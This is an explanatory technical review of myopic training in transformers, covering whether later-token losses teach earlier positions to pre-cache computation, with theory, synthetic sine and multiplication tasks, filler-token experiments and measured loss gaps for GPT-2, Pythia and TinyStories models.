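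In the example, the myopic gradient is 5w + v − 7, where w is the current weight and v is the past weight. Its rates of change with respect to w and v are 5 and 1, which sum to 6. With a step size of 0.1, each step therefore multiplies the weight's distance from 7/6 by 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.4. Starting from 1, the weight goes to 1.1, 1.14 and 1.156.

If the factor that connects position 1 to position 2 changes from ½ to −3, the myopic gradient becomes 5w − 6v − 7. An attention weight can't be negative, but the value matrix can reverse a number's sign and enlarge it. The two rates now add up to −1, and the only myopic solution is w = −7. Unless the weight starts exactly there, every myopic step moves it farther from that solution, however small the step. f is still strongly convex and smooth, and standard training on the same model converges to about −0.38. So the first two conditions are not enough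 to guarantee that myopic training converges.

Wu and colleagues show in a separate theorem that forward bias is unnecessary when each position has its own weights. Later positions don't affect position 1, so its weights converge first. The computation at position 1 is then almost constant, so position 2's weights converge next, and so on through the sequence. This argument fails when positions share weights, because every update made for a late position also changes the computation at earlier ones.

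Strong convexity fails for real transformers. If two neurons in a feed-forward layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function with different weights, so the loss usually has many equally good minima, while a strongly convex function would have one. Strong convexity also excludes the running sum that doesn't raise a position's own loss, because that loss would be flat along the weights that maintain the sum.

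Smoothness depends on the network's design. Wu and colleagues use ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, in the small networks for their synthetic task, and GELU, which is smooth, in their language models. Even with GELU, a single bound L for all possible weights is doubtful because layers multiply one another's outputs, though a bound may hold over the limited range of weights reached during training.

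Wu and colleagues consider forward bias plausible for transformers because the past influences a prediction only through attention, while the current computation involves both attention and the feed-forward networks. They found that Pythia-410M's own-loss gradient was larger than its future-loss gradient. This also suggests forward bias but doesn't test it, because the condition concerns how gradients change rather than how large they are. The theorem also assumes plain gradient descent on the exact average loss, whereas the experiments use AdamW on batches of text.

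For language models, then, the theorem confirms that the method has the right target but doesn't guarantee reaching it. A weaker result holds without convexity. If plain myopic descent converges, the gradient with respect to the current weights must be zero at that point, as it is for any myopic model in the interior of the weight space. But the resulting model may be far from the best one for the past it reads. A measured gap is a difference between the results of two training procedures, so if myopic descent is the less stable one, some of the gap will come from that instability.

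### The myopic attention mechanism

To train this way, each position has to attend to its own hidden state as usual but to detached copies of the other positions' hidden states. Processing one position at a time would work but would be very slow. Wu and colleagues derive a formula that handles all positions in parallel.

Let X be the matrix of hidden states entering a layer, with one row per position. One attention head computes queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V. The myopic version also computes a second set of keys and values from a detached copy of X:

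K̃ = sg(X)W_K and Ṽ = sg(X)W_V,

where sg is the stop-gradient. Leaving out the causal mask and the usual scaling of the scores, the attention weights A and the output Ỹ are

A = softmax(QK̃ᵀ + diag(Q(K − K̃)ᵀ))

Ỹ = AṼ + diag(A)(V − Ṽ).

The diag operation keeps the entries on a matrix's diagonal, where a position attends to itself, and sets the rest to zero. In the first formula, it replaces the detached key with the ordinary key in each position's score for itself. In the second, it does the same for the values. Queries don't need a detached copy because each position uses only its own query.

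In the forward pass, K equals K̃ and V equals Ṽ, so both corrections are zero and the output matches ordinary attention. The backward pass differs from ordinary attention because the hidden states at "My" and "grandma" receive no gradient from this head's output at "makes". The hidden state at "makes" still receives a gradient through the weight of 0.24 that it gives its own value.

The appendix to Wu and colleagues' paper has a sign error in the formula for a single position's output. The formula subtracts the correction aᵢᵢ(vᵢ − ṽᵢ), where aᵢᵢ is the weight that position i gives itself. The line before it implies that the correction should be added, and the final matrix formula correctly adds it. The error would be hard to notice in a program for myopic descent because the correction is zero in the forward pass, so the predictions and the loss would look normal. But the gradient that reaches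 a position's hidden state through its own value would have the wrong sign, and training would push that part of the computation in the wrong direction.

The same formulas work with other choices of K̃ and Ṽ. Taking them from a frozen model gives the network used to estimate the local myopia bonus. Setting them to zero gives what Wu and colleagues call a "transformer bigram" model, a baseline that gets no information about earlier words. A zero key produces a score of zero rather than minus infinity, so the earlier positions still take up some attention weight but add nothing to the output. A position's own value therefore counts for less when more positions come before it, which can reveal how far into the text the position is, but not which words came before it.

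### Where exactly to cut

Wu and colleagues detach X *before* multiplying it by W_K and W_V, so later losses still train those two matrices. They present this as a choice to treat the transformer as a function of past hidden states, which assigns the matrices to the attending position. One could equally assign them to the position being attended to, which matches how models usually generate text: they compute each position's keys and values once and store them for later use.

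The sentence in which Rofin and colleagues describe their cut, taken literally, puts it after the multiplication:

K̃ = sg(XW_K) and Ṽ = sg(XW_V).

This stricter cut can determine whether there is a gap at all. Suppose the two-position example has a value weight u, so that prediction 2 is h₂ + ½uh₁, and training adjusts both u and the shared weight w. Standard training can reach a loss of zero with w = 1 and u = 2. If the cut comes before the multiplication by u, loss 2 can still train u, so myopic training reaches the same solution and the gap is zero. If the stricter cut is used, after the multiplication, u receives no gradient. With u starting at 1, myopic training then settles at w = 7/6 with a loss of 0.278, all of which counts as a gap. This gap arises only because the stricter cut keeps the model from learning how to use h₁, even though position 1 never needed to prepare anything for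 position 2.

The effect should be less extreme in a real transformer. The key and value matrices still get some training from positions attending to themselves, and the query matrix can adapt to the resulting keys. In GPT-2 small, each head computes 64-number keys from a hidden state of 768 numbers. Under the stricter cut, training can adjust how the queries use those 64 numbers, but losses at reading positions can't influence which 64 numbers the key matrix extracts. Heads that need particular information in their keys would probably learn more slowly or less well, and some of the resulting increase in loss would look like evidence for pre-caching.

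It is unclear from the two papers whether their programs differ. Rofin and colleagues credit the method to Wu and colleagues and mention no change to it, so their sentence may be a loose summary of the same procedure. Both groups have released code, and checking the line that detaches the tensor would show whether the procedures match. Until someone checks, the stricter cut remains one possible reason why Rofin and colleagues measured a far larger gap on text, along with different data and much smaller models.

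## Tasks that can only be solved by computing ahead

Wu and colleagues invented a task to test whether the future-loss gradient can produce pre-caching at all. In this task, a number computed at one position is useless there but helps at the next ten positions. A small transformer solved the task with standard training but failed with myopic training. Wu and colleagues then compared the two training methods on multiplication, where they also tested whether a model can use meaningless padding for intermediate computation.

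### A sum of ten sines

Each position receives two inputs. One is a number x from a standard normal distribution, and the other is a switch z, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. When the switch is 0, the model only has to output x. When it is 1, the model has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs:

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ.

The target at position n never includes sin(10xₙ), and all the inputs are independent, so computing it does not help there. It becomes useful only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions.

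Wu and colleagues describe two ways for a two-layer transformer to do this. In the pre-caching algorithm, layer 1 computes sin(10x) for the current input at every position, and layer 2 attends to the ten previous positions and adds up their sines. In the brute-force algorithm, layer 1 does nothing, so layer 2 has to gather the ten raw inputs and compute all ten sines in one pass through its feed-forward network.

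Brute force is much harder for that network. Nearly all the inputs fall between −3 and 3, where sin(10x) goes through about 9.5 full cycles. The feed-forward network has 512 ReLU neurons, each of which can add one bend to a piecewise linear curve. That allows about 54 bends per cycle if the network approximates a single sine, but only about five if it has to approximate ten.

Attention makes brute force even harder. If layer 1 doesn't change the inputs, each of the two attention heads in layer 2 returns roughly a weighted average of the ten numbers, and the sines of the separate numbers can't be recovered from two averages. A trained model could learn to use layer 1 to get around part of this problem.

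Wu and colleagues trained two-layer models with 128-dimensional hidden states on 30 million sequences of 64 positions each, with p set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They used the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors below 1 and grows linearly beyond that. The table gives this loss divided by p, since the sum is the target at only a fraction p of positions. The second column is the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, which is (1 − p)¹⁰.

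| p | Chance a sine is never needed | Standard | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

For comparison, Wu and colleagues give a loss of 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. That figure makes sense only for the positions where the sum is the target, because at p = 0.01 such a model would also get x wrong at the other 99 percent of positions, and its normalized loss would be above 40. The myopic models therefore learned to copy x but learned little or nothing about the sum, while the standard models learned both. The standard models' normalized loss is higher at p = 0.01 largely because the loss is divided by such a small p. Before division it was about 0.001, much the same as at p = 0.3.

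### The sine appears in layer 1

Linear probes of the standard models found the pattern expected from the pre-caching algorithm. Before layer 1, the hidden state at position n correlated only with xₙ. After layer 1, it also contained sin(10xₙ), but none of the sines of earlier inputs. After layer 2, the probes found the sines of all ten previous inputs. These ten sines shared a single direction in the hidden state, as they would if the model stored only their sum.

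The probes can't have computed the sine from x, because the correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰ for normally distributed x, so no linear function of x approximates the sine well. In the myopic model, the probe correlations suggested a crude form of brute force.

At p = 0.01, the pre-cached sine goes unused nine times out of ten. The model still computes it at every position because the switch can't be predicted. One reason such a rare benefit was enough to train the computation may be that copying x takes little of the network, which leaves plenty of capacity for the sine. The Adam-type optimizer would also have helped, since it compensates for small gradients. The experiment doesn't show whether such a rare benefit would be enough if position n had a difficult prediction of its own to make.

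### A solution without pre-caching

A small change to Wu and colleagues' algorithm lets a transformer do well on this task without pre-caching, which they conclude is impossible. When p = 1, every position has to output the sum. Layer 1 at position n can attend to position n − 1 and compute sin(10xₙ₋₁). This is one of the ten terms in position n's own target, so computing it helps reduce the loss at position n. Layer 2 then adds up what layer 1 computed at position n and at the nine positions before it, which are the ten terms of the sum.

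Here the sines are breadcrumbs. A two-layer transformer can easily implement the solution, which needs the same feed-forward computation as the pre-caching algorithm plus an attention head that looks one position back. The resulting model would meet the definition of a myopic model and have a loss near zero, so the myopia gap in the strict sense should also be close to zero.

Myopic descent did not find this solution. At p = 1 the myopic model did no better than outputting zero, probably because the gradient from a position's own loss pushes only weakly toward the solution. Computing one of the ten sines removes just a tenth of the variance in the position's target, and even that requires learning the attention pattern and a rapidly oscillating function together. Standard training has an easier start because each position can compute the sine of its own input, and gradients from up to ten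 later losses reinforce that computation.

The experiment is still good evidence that the future-loss gradient can produce pre-caching, because the probes found the sine at a position where the prediction didn't need it. The difference in loss is weaker evidence that the task requires pre-caching, because it measures how much harder the task is to learn without that gradient.

### Multiplication

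Multiplication is a more familiar task with the same structure. While a model reads the digits of two random numbers, computing any part of their product doesn't help it predict the next digit. It needs the product once it reaches the equals sign, and a model with only a few layers per position would benefit from starting the computation before then.

Wu and colleagues trained the GPT-2 small architecture from scratch on 10 million multiplications of numbers with up to eight digits. They wrote each digit as a separate token, put the least significant digit first, and padded with zeros to a fixed length. With a length of four, 73 becomes 3700, 45 becomes 5400, and their product, 3285, becomes 58230000. They tested 1,024 examples for each combination of lengths and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

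When either number had three digits or fewer, both models answered nearly every problem correctly. With two eight-digit numbers, both almost always failed. They parted in between:

| Digits in first × second number | Standard | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 5 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 × 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 7 × 4 | 96% | 60% |
| 6 × 5 | 59% | 27% |
| 8 × 4 | 51% | 41% |

Scoring whole answers exaggerates differences in per-digit accuracy. The product of a four-digit and an eight-digit number usually has twelve digits. If errors at each digit were independent, getting 26 percent of these products right would take about 89 percent accuracy per digit. So the myopic model had learned a good deal about multiplication, but made too many mistakes to get long answers right reliably.

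The order of the numbers also matters. The standard model solved 99 percent of the 4 × 8 problems but only 51 percent of the 8 × 4 problems, while the myopic model did better on 8 × 4. One explanation is that the standard model starts multiplying while it processes the second number. In a 4 × 8 problem, eight positions could each multiply their own digit by a four-digit number, whereas in an 8 × 4 problem only four positions could do this work, and each would have to multiply its digit by an eight-digit number. Myopic training doesn't reward starting the multiplication before the equals sign, so the myopic model would gain nothing from the extra positions. Probes at the digits of the second number could test this explanation.

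### Padding as working space

If a standard model works on the product at earlier positions, giving it more earlier positions should help, even if the extra tokens carry no information. Wu and colleagues tested this with numbers of at most five digits. They padded the numbers to exactly five digits in one dataset and to ten in another, and trained a standard model and a myopic model on each dataset.

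Since the digits are in reverse order, the padding comes after each number. By the time the model reaches the zeros after the second number, it has read both numbers, and the next token is usually another zero. It could use those positions to work on the product.

The standard model improved with the longer padding and got 99 percent of the products of two five-digit numbers right. The myopic model got worse:

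| Digits | Myopic, padded to 5 | Myopic, padded to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 98% | 43% |
| 4 × 5 | 79% | 24% |
| 5 × 4 | 82% | 22% |
| 5 × 5 | 39% | 5% |

Wu and colleagues had predicted that the myopic model wouldn't benefit, since intermediate products don't help it predict the next zero. They attribute its decline to the longer input, which makes it harder for attention to find the right digits. The standard model improved despite the same difficulty, as one would expect if it was computing at the zeros, although Wu and colleagues did not probe the hidden states there.

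### Filler tokens in large models

Zeros used this way are filler tokens, which are tokens without relevant content placed before an answer. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post on work done at Redwood Research, reported no benefit in early tests on the large models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that small transformers could learn to use dots for computation, but only with training designed for the purpose.

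More recent models can benefit from filler tokens without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer math problems immediately, with no written reasoning. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on 907 fairly easy competition problems from 45.2 to 51.0 percent. The prompt's wording did not cause the gain. Accuracy was 45.8 percent when he told the model that filler would follow but left it out, and 50.4 percent when he included the filler without explaining it.

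Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, with filler that counted to 100. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, used problems with a clear intermediate step, such as a chain of equations in which each variable depends on the one before. The results vary widely:

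| Model | Task | No filler | Filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Qwen3-235B | Multiplication | 69.6% | 69.2% | Baherwani and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Competition problems | 46.1% | 53.3% | Greenblatt |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Arithmetic | 53.2% | 31.8% | Greenblatt |
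| GPT-5.1 | Competition problems | 20.9% | 20.4% | Greenblatt |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chained equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | Brauer and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Chained equations | 18.4% | 36.4% | Brauer and colleagues |

Baherwani and colleagues measured their largest gain on arithmetic, where Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61.7 to 91.7 percent. This result is unreliable because the model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions not to, and they discarded those answers, which may have left mostly the easier problems.

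The choice of filler also affects performance. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested smaller models on multiple-choice questions. For SmolLM, periods worked best on a general knowledge benchmark and line breaks on a science benchmark. Using more than 64 padding tokens severely reduced the performance of every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which uses its end-of-text token for padding.

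### What the models compute over the dots

Better answers alone don't show that a model uses the filler to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question. The filler still improved the model's multiplication, so some of the gain must have come from something other than work on the question, perhaps a change in how the model distributed its attention.

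In other cases there is good evidence that models use filler tokens to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question did not help in their tasks, as one would expect if the computation at the filler positions depends on the question. They also examined DeepSeek V3's hidden states at the filler dots while it answered questions like "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They used the logit lens, which converts hidden states into token probabilities using the model's own final step. The first atomic number appeared at early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer, but only when the model answered correctly.

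To test whether the model used these numbers, researchers took the keys and values stored at the dots for one question, the donor, and inserted them into the model's run on another. Each question asked for a fact plus a number, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and the two questions in a pair had the same number but different facts. After the transplant, the correct answer to the donor question rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time. In the two-fact task, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first atomic number was easiest to read produced 93 percent of the effect of transplanting all the dots, so it matters which positions are transplanted.

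At a dot followed by another dot, computing the atomic number of tungsten doesn't help the model predict the next token. The computation therefore looks like pre-caching, but it is pre-caching only if the model learned to do it there because later positions use the result. These experiments can't establish that, because they were done on trained models and didn't include the gradients from training.

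Circuit sharing could produce the same behavior. In ordinary text, an answer often directly follows a question, so the loss at the end of a question can train a model to retrieve the answer there. The same weights also operate at the dots, where they may retrieve the same facts even though no loss trains them to do so there. The loss at the final position can then train the model to read those facts, and none of this needs the future-loss gradient. Brauer and colleagues made an observation that fits this account. In the chained equations, the intermediate values appeared across the dots in the same order of layers as they did at the answer position when there was no filler, as if the model's usual computation were spread over more positions.

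An open gradient path also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use filler. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the answers. The gradient from the answer tokens still flowed back through the hidden states at the filler positions. The model came to strongly favor certain kinds of filler, such as the names of colors and fruits, but gained no lasting advantage from them. Supervised fine-tuning didn't produce a lasting advantage either. Both attempts involved a single model and are weak evidence about what pretraining can do.

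To separate pre-caching from circuit sharing in these models, researchers would need to train a large model myopically and then test it with filler. The zero-padding experiment did this on a small scale and found that filler gave no benefit without the future-loss gradient. But that model was trained only on multiplication, where computing a product doesn't help predict the tokens before the equals sign.

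In ordinary text, unlike in the synthetic tasks, breadcrumbs may already supply most of what later positions need. The synthetic tasks show that later-token losses can train a computation that the current prediction doesn't need, but not how often such a computation helps on ordinary text. To find out, researchers have to train a language model with the gradient from later-token losses to earlier positions cut, and measure how much worse the model becomes.

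## What blocking the gradient costs on natural language

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer with 124 million parameters, with and without the future-loss gradient. Both models started from random weights and trained for one pass over 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a dataset of search-engine questions and web text, with each passage cut to 64 tokens. The standard model reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token, and the myopic model, trained without the future-loss gradient, reached 3.40.

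### GPT-2 trained from scratch

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the two networks described earlier. The "local myopic" network reads the frozen standard model's hidden states from earlier positions, while the "transformer bigram" gets no information about earlier words.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Local myopic | 3.26 | 26.0 |
| Standard | 3.28 | 26.6 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30.0 |
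| Transformer bigram | 5.33 | 206 |

Myopic training raised GPT-2's perplexity by about 13 percent, and removing access to earlier positions made it almost eight times as high as the standard model's. That access therefore lowers the standard model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model gets 1.93 nats of that reduction, or 94 percent. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 gains from its past hidden states.

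The difference of 0.12 nats is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, two training runs of a similar 12-layer transformer with different random seeds ended within about 0.006 nats of each other, although those runs were much longer. The local myopia bonus of 0.02 is less certain, since rounding alone could put it anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03.

The bonus estimate also has a bias unrelated to myopia. The local myopic network reads fully trained hidden states from its first update, whereas the standard model read hidden states that were still poor for much of its training. This advantage would make the bonus look too large. Freezing the keys and values would make it look too small, as explained earlier, so the overall estimate could be too high or too low.

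Both GPT-2 models were also far from fully trained. Their training covered about 294 million tokens in roughly 9,000 updates, while Monea and colleagues trained a model of nearly the same size on 20 billion tokens, 68 times as many. With more training, the gap could close if the myopic model learns the same things more slowly, or grow if the standard model needs a long time to develop its more elaborate preparation for later tokens. Wu and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, so some of the gap may also come from settings that suit standard training better.

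### The gap grows along the sequence

Wu and colleagues also measured the loss at each of the 64 positions. They moved a 64-token window along a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of old books, so the same word appears near the start of one window and near the end of another. The comparison between positions therefore depends mainly on how much text comes before the word.

Near the start of the window, the myopic model had the lower loss, but it fell behind as the context grew longer. Averaged over all positions, the standard model's loss was 4.67 (perplexity 107) and the myopic model's was 4.77 (perplexity 118). Both did much worse than on MS MARCO because they had never trained on books, but the difference between them was similar, at 0.10 nats.

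The crossing fits the bonus and malus described earlier. The first position has no past, so the myopic model can't be hurt there by less useful earlier computation. It can still gain, because its training never traded accuracy at this position for accuracy later. Further along, each position has more predecessors that could have computed something useful for it but did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that this disadvantage may compound along the sequence.

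The myopic model's early lead could also come from sharing weights across positions. If its past hidden states are less useful, training will push the weights toward predicting the next token from the current one alone. That would help most at the start of the window, where there is little earlier context, even if preparing for later tokens did not hurt the standard model's predictions there. Attention sinks could contribute too. Standard training shapes the first position's hidden state partly for its role as a sink, which may make the prediction at that position worse.

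Because the average of 0.10 includes some negative values, the gap at later positions must exceed 0.10. If the gap was still rising at position 64, longer passages would have produced a larger average, but if it had leveled off, the average would have changed little.

### Pythia from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters

To test whether the gap depends on model size, Wu and colleagues trained models of eight sizes from the Pythia family, which share the same design and range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each size with both methods on the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The sequences came from the Pile, the large text collection on which Pythia's developers had originally trained all the models.

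The gap in validation loss grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. The difference in performance followed a similar pattern on four benchmarks: LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), PIQA (physical common sense), SciQ and ARC-Easy (both science questions). Wu and colleagues conclude that pre-caching becomes more important with scale and is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

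Wu and colleagues started from the released checkpoints, which standard training had produced, because ten million short sequences are too few to train the larger models from scratch. Myopic training doesn't alter the forward pass, so the two versions of each model were identical before the first update and the gap was zero. Any gap measured later developed over 640 million tokens of further training, a small fraction of the roughly 300 billion used to train the original models.

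The inherited weights could distort the result in either direction. For example, standard training may have taught a few neurons to record something at "grandma" that only later positions use. If recording it doesn't interfere with the prediction at "grandma", the own-loss gradient may not remove it. The "myopic" model then keeps some pre-caching that myopic training alone could not easily have produced, and the measured gap is too small.

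If the neurons do have some other use at "grandma", the own-loss gradient will repurpose them while later layers still rely on the information they used to carry. Standard fine-tuning would correct this damage through the future-loss gradient. A model trained myopically from scratch would never have depended on those neurons and might have found another way to make the later prediction. The gap is then too large, because it partly measures the disruption of existing computation. Larger models may have more of this computation, which would make the gap grow with model size even if myopic models trained from scratch showed no such trend.

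The training settings make the trend harder to interpret as well. Wu and colleagues used the same settings for both versions of each model, so the comparison at each size is fair. But they used smaller batches for the larger models, which therefore received many more updates from the same data:

| Pythia models | Learning rate | Sequences per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M, 31M | 0.0004 | 512 | 19,500 |
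| 70M, 160M | 0.00012 | 512 | 19,500 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | 39,100 |
| 1B, 1.4B | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,100 |
| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | 156,300 |

With an Adam-type optimizer, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the learning rate times the number of updates is a rough limit on how far each weight can move from its starting value. That limit is about five times higher for the 2.8B model than for the 70M model. If the gap grows with how far myopic updates have moved a model from its standard starting point, it would rise over this range for that reason alone. The two smallest models, which Wu and colleagues leave out of the trend, had a learning rate more than three times that of the 70M model.

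The cleanest comparisons are 70M with 160M and 1B with 1.4B, because the models in each pair have the same settings. A larger gap in the bigger model of either pair can't come from a difference in batch size or learning rate, though it could come from disruption. The Pythia results are good evidence that larger models lose more when training continues without the future-loss gradient, but much weaker evidence that a large model trained myopically from the start would have a larger gap than GPT-2 small.

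### A much larger gap on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers and 128-dimensional hidden states from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Averaged over ten random seeds, the loss was 2.53 ± 0.10 for the standard models and 3.29 ± 0.02 for the myopic models.

The difference is 0.76 nats, more than six times the difference for GPT-2 and far larger than the variation between seeds. Blocking the gradient more than doubled perplexity, from 12.6 for the standard models to 26.8 for the myopic models.

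These models predicted the stories much better when they trained with the future-loss gradient. Rofin and colleagues take this as evidence that coherent text generation requires pre-caching, but that claim is broader than the loss supports. A higher average loss could come from incoherent plots, but also from worse guesses about names, objects or common phrases.

| | GPT-2 small | TinyStories model |
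|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Hidden state size | 768 | 128 |
| Weights in the layers | about 85 million | about 0.8 million |
| Text | Web passages | Children's stories |
| Sequence length | 64 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Updates | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens processed | 294 million | 66 million |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 nats | 0.76 nats |
| Increase in perplexity | 13% | 114% |

### Why the two gaps differ so much

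Sequence length can't explain the difference, since both experiments used 64-token sequences. Model size, text and training length all differ, and the position of the gradient cut may too. No published experiment varies these factors one at a time, so the following discussion of how much each contributes is conjecture.

As in the receipt example, a shallow model gains more from spreading a computation over several positions, so the four-layer models may depend more on preparation than GPT-2 does. The gap would then shrink as models get larger, but in the Pythia experiment it widened. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning produced the Pythia trend, or if large models learn useful kinds of preparation that small ones can't.

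Preparing for later tokens may also help more on the stories than on web passages, because children's stories often repeat names and phrases. If a story mentions "the red ball" and later reads "the red", a transformer can predict "ball" by finding an earlier position that follows "red" and copying the word there. This requires the position of the first "ball" to have already recorded that "red" came before it. That record greatly reduces later losses, but it may help only a little in predicting the word that follows "ball".

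Such records matter in ordinary models. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* disabled the three attention heads that attended most to the preceding token in a trained 12-layer transformer. Loss rose by 0.096 nats on average and by 0.300 on tokens that completed a word pair first seen more than 64 positions earlier. Disabling comparison heads produced increases of only 0.025 and 0.018. Rofin and colleagues argue that myopic training prevents a model from learning circuits of this kind for use at later positions. But the preceding token also helps predict the next one, so myopic training can still favor recording it. Nobody has tested whether the TinyStories gap is concentrated on repeated words.

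Training length is another plausible cause. If myopic training is slower, stopping early will exaggerate how far behind the myopic models would eventually be. Rofin and colleagues stopped after 1,000 updates, or four passes over 256,000 story excerpts. The myopic models were well behind from very early in training. The standard models also varied five times as much between seeds as the myopic ones, perhaps because some had learned a useful circuit by the end and others were still learning it. In that case, the measured gap depends heavily on when training stopped.

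Instability is a less likely explanation, because all ten myopic runs on TinyStories ended at nearly the same loss. Myopic training was much less stable than standard training when Rofin and colleagues trained a model on moves from the board game Othello, and it did not reach the same performance there.

Finally, if Rofin and colleagues did use the stricter cut, after the keys and values, that alone could account for some of the gap. This explanation is the easiest to check, because training a four-layer model with the cut in either place takes little compute. If both versions gave a gap near 0.76, the cause would have to be the model, the text or the length of training.

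The TinyStories experiment also lacks a baseline model without access to earlier tokens, which is needed to calculate how much of the benefit of context the myopic models keep. For GPT-2, which has this baseline, the myopic model keeps 94 percent. The TinyStories myopic models would keep 69 percent if the baseline's loss were 5, but only 48 percent if it were 4.

### Whether 0.12 nats is small

Wu and colleagues call the GPT-2 gap relatively small and see no significant tradeoff between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper replied that the myopia gap is probably more relevant than the local myopia bonus and that it shows a fairly substantial effect, but agreed that the result is some evidence against a huge effect on natural language.

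Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. The local myopia bonus of 0.02 nats suggests that preparing for later tokens makes GPT-2's current predictions only slightly worse, but it doesn't show how much the model prepares. The myopia gap is the better guide to that, although it also includes any difficulty that myopic training has in finding a good solution.

Whether the gap is large also depends on the comparison. It is small next to the 2.05 nats that GPT-2 gains from its past. It is large next to the improvements that researchers usually get from bigger models or more data:

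| Change to a standard transformer | Reduction in loss (nats) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 53M to 131M parameters | 0.249 | Monea and colleagues |
| 131M to 379M parameters | 0.210 | Monea and colleagues |
| 831M to 1.68B parameters | 0.079 | Monea and colleagues |
| 12 to 24 layers | 0.109 | *Which State Should Prediction Read?* |
| 20B to 47B training tokens, with 1.68B parameters | about 0.07 | Monea and colleagues |

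A difference of 0.12 nats in loss is slightly more than the gain from doubling the number of layers in a model of about GPT-2's size. Interpolating between the models of Monea and colleagues gives a similar result. With 0.12 nats added to its loss, their 131-million-parameter model would match a standard model of about 85 million parameters. It would need about 240 million parameters to recover the loss through size alone.

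This conversion is rough, because Monea and colleagues trained on different text and for much longer. Wu and colleagues stopped early in training, when loss falls quickly, so a modest amount of extra data might have made up the 0.12 nats. The TinyStories result needs even more caution. Its gap of 0.76 nats exceeds the 0.65-nat improvement that Monea and colleagues got by going from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters. But after only 1,000 updates, a gap of that size may reflect how fast the models learn more than how good they can become.

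*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divided the layers of a transformer into blocks, gave each block its own prediction loss and blocked the gradient between blocks. Information still passed upward, but the losses of the upper blocks could not train the lower blocks to compute features useful to the upper ones. In a model with 125 million parameters and four blocks, this raised the loss by 0.074 to 0.132 nats, depending on the design of the local losses. Cutting the gradient between positions in GPT-2 raises the loss by an amount within that range.

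With 400 million parameters, the increase in loss from cutting the gradient between blocks fell to between 0.062 and 0.112 nats. Pythia showed the opposite trend, but a cut between layers may not behave like one between positions. The design with the smallest increase trained the lowest block to predict several upcoming tokens instead of one. How much a gradient cut raises the loss therefore depends partly on what replaces the missing signal, and myopic training does not replace it.

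The 94 percent figure also has a weakness, because the transformer bigram model it uses as a baseline is very easy to beat. Much of the benefit of context comes from knowing which words came earlier, and a myopic model can still access those words. A more informative baseline would let later positions read the earlier words but none of the computation done on them.

For example, suppose such a model had a loss of 3.70 (an invented figure, since Wu and colleagues do not report this baseline). Computation at earlier positions would then lower the standard model's loss by 0.42 nats and the myopic model's by 0.30. The myopic model would keep only 71 percent of that benefit, even though the gap between the two models is still 0.12. Until someone measures the baseline, the 94 percent shows that the myopic model keeps most of the benefit of *context*, but it is weaker evidence about the benefit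 of earlier *computation*.

An average over tokens can also hide large effects on a few of them. A gap of 0.12 nats could mean that every prediction gets slightly worse, or that 5 percent of predictions get worse by 2.4 nats, which would cut the probability of the correct token to about a tenth of its value, while the rest stay the same. A gap concentrated in a few tokens would suggest that particular computations, such as copying a name or tracking a list, depend on the future-loss gradient. The results by position don't distinguish between these cases, because each position averages over many kinds of token.

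### Longer texts and larger models

Both experiments used 64-token sequences, so neither could detect preparation for tokens further ahead than that. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* took a transformer trained on 4,096-token sequences and restricted attention in every layer to the nearest 64 positions, which raised the loss by 0.36 nats. The increase would probably be smaller in a model trained under that restriction, since it could adapt. Even so, ordinary models use a good deal of information from further back, and the myopia experiments don't test whether any of it comes from pre-caching.

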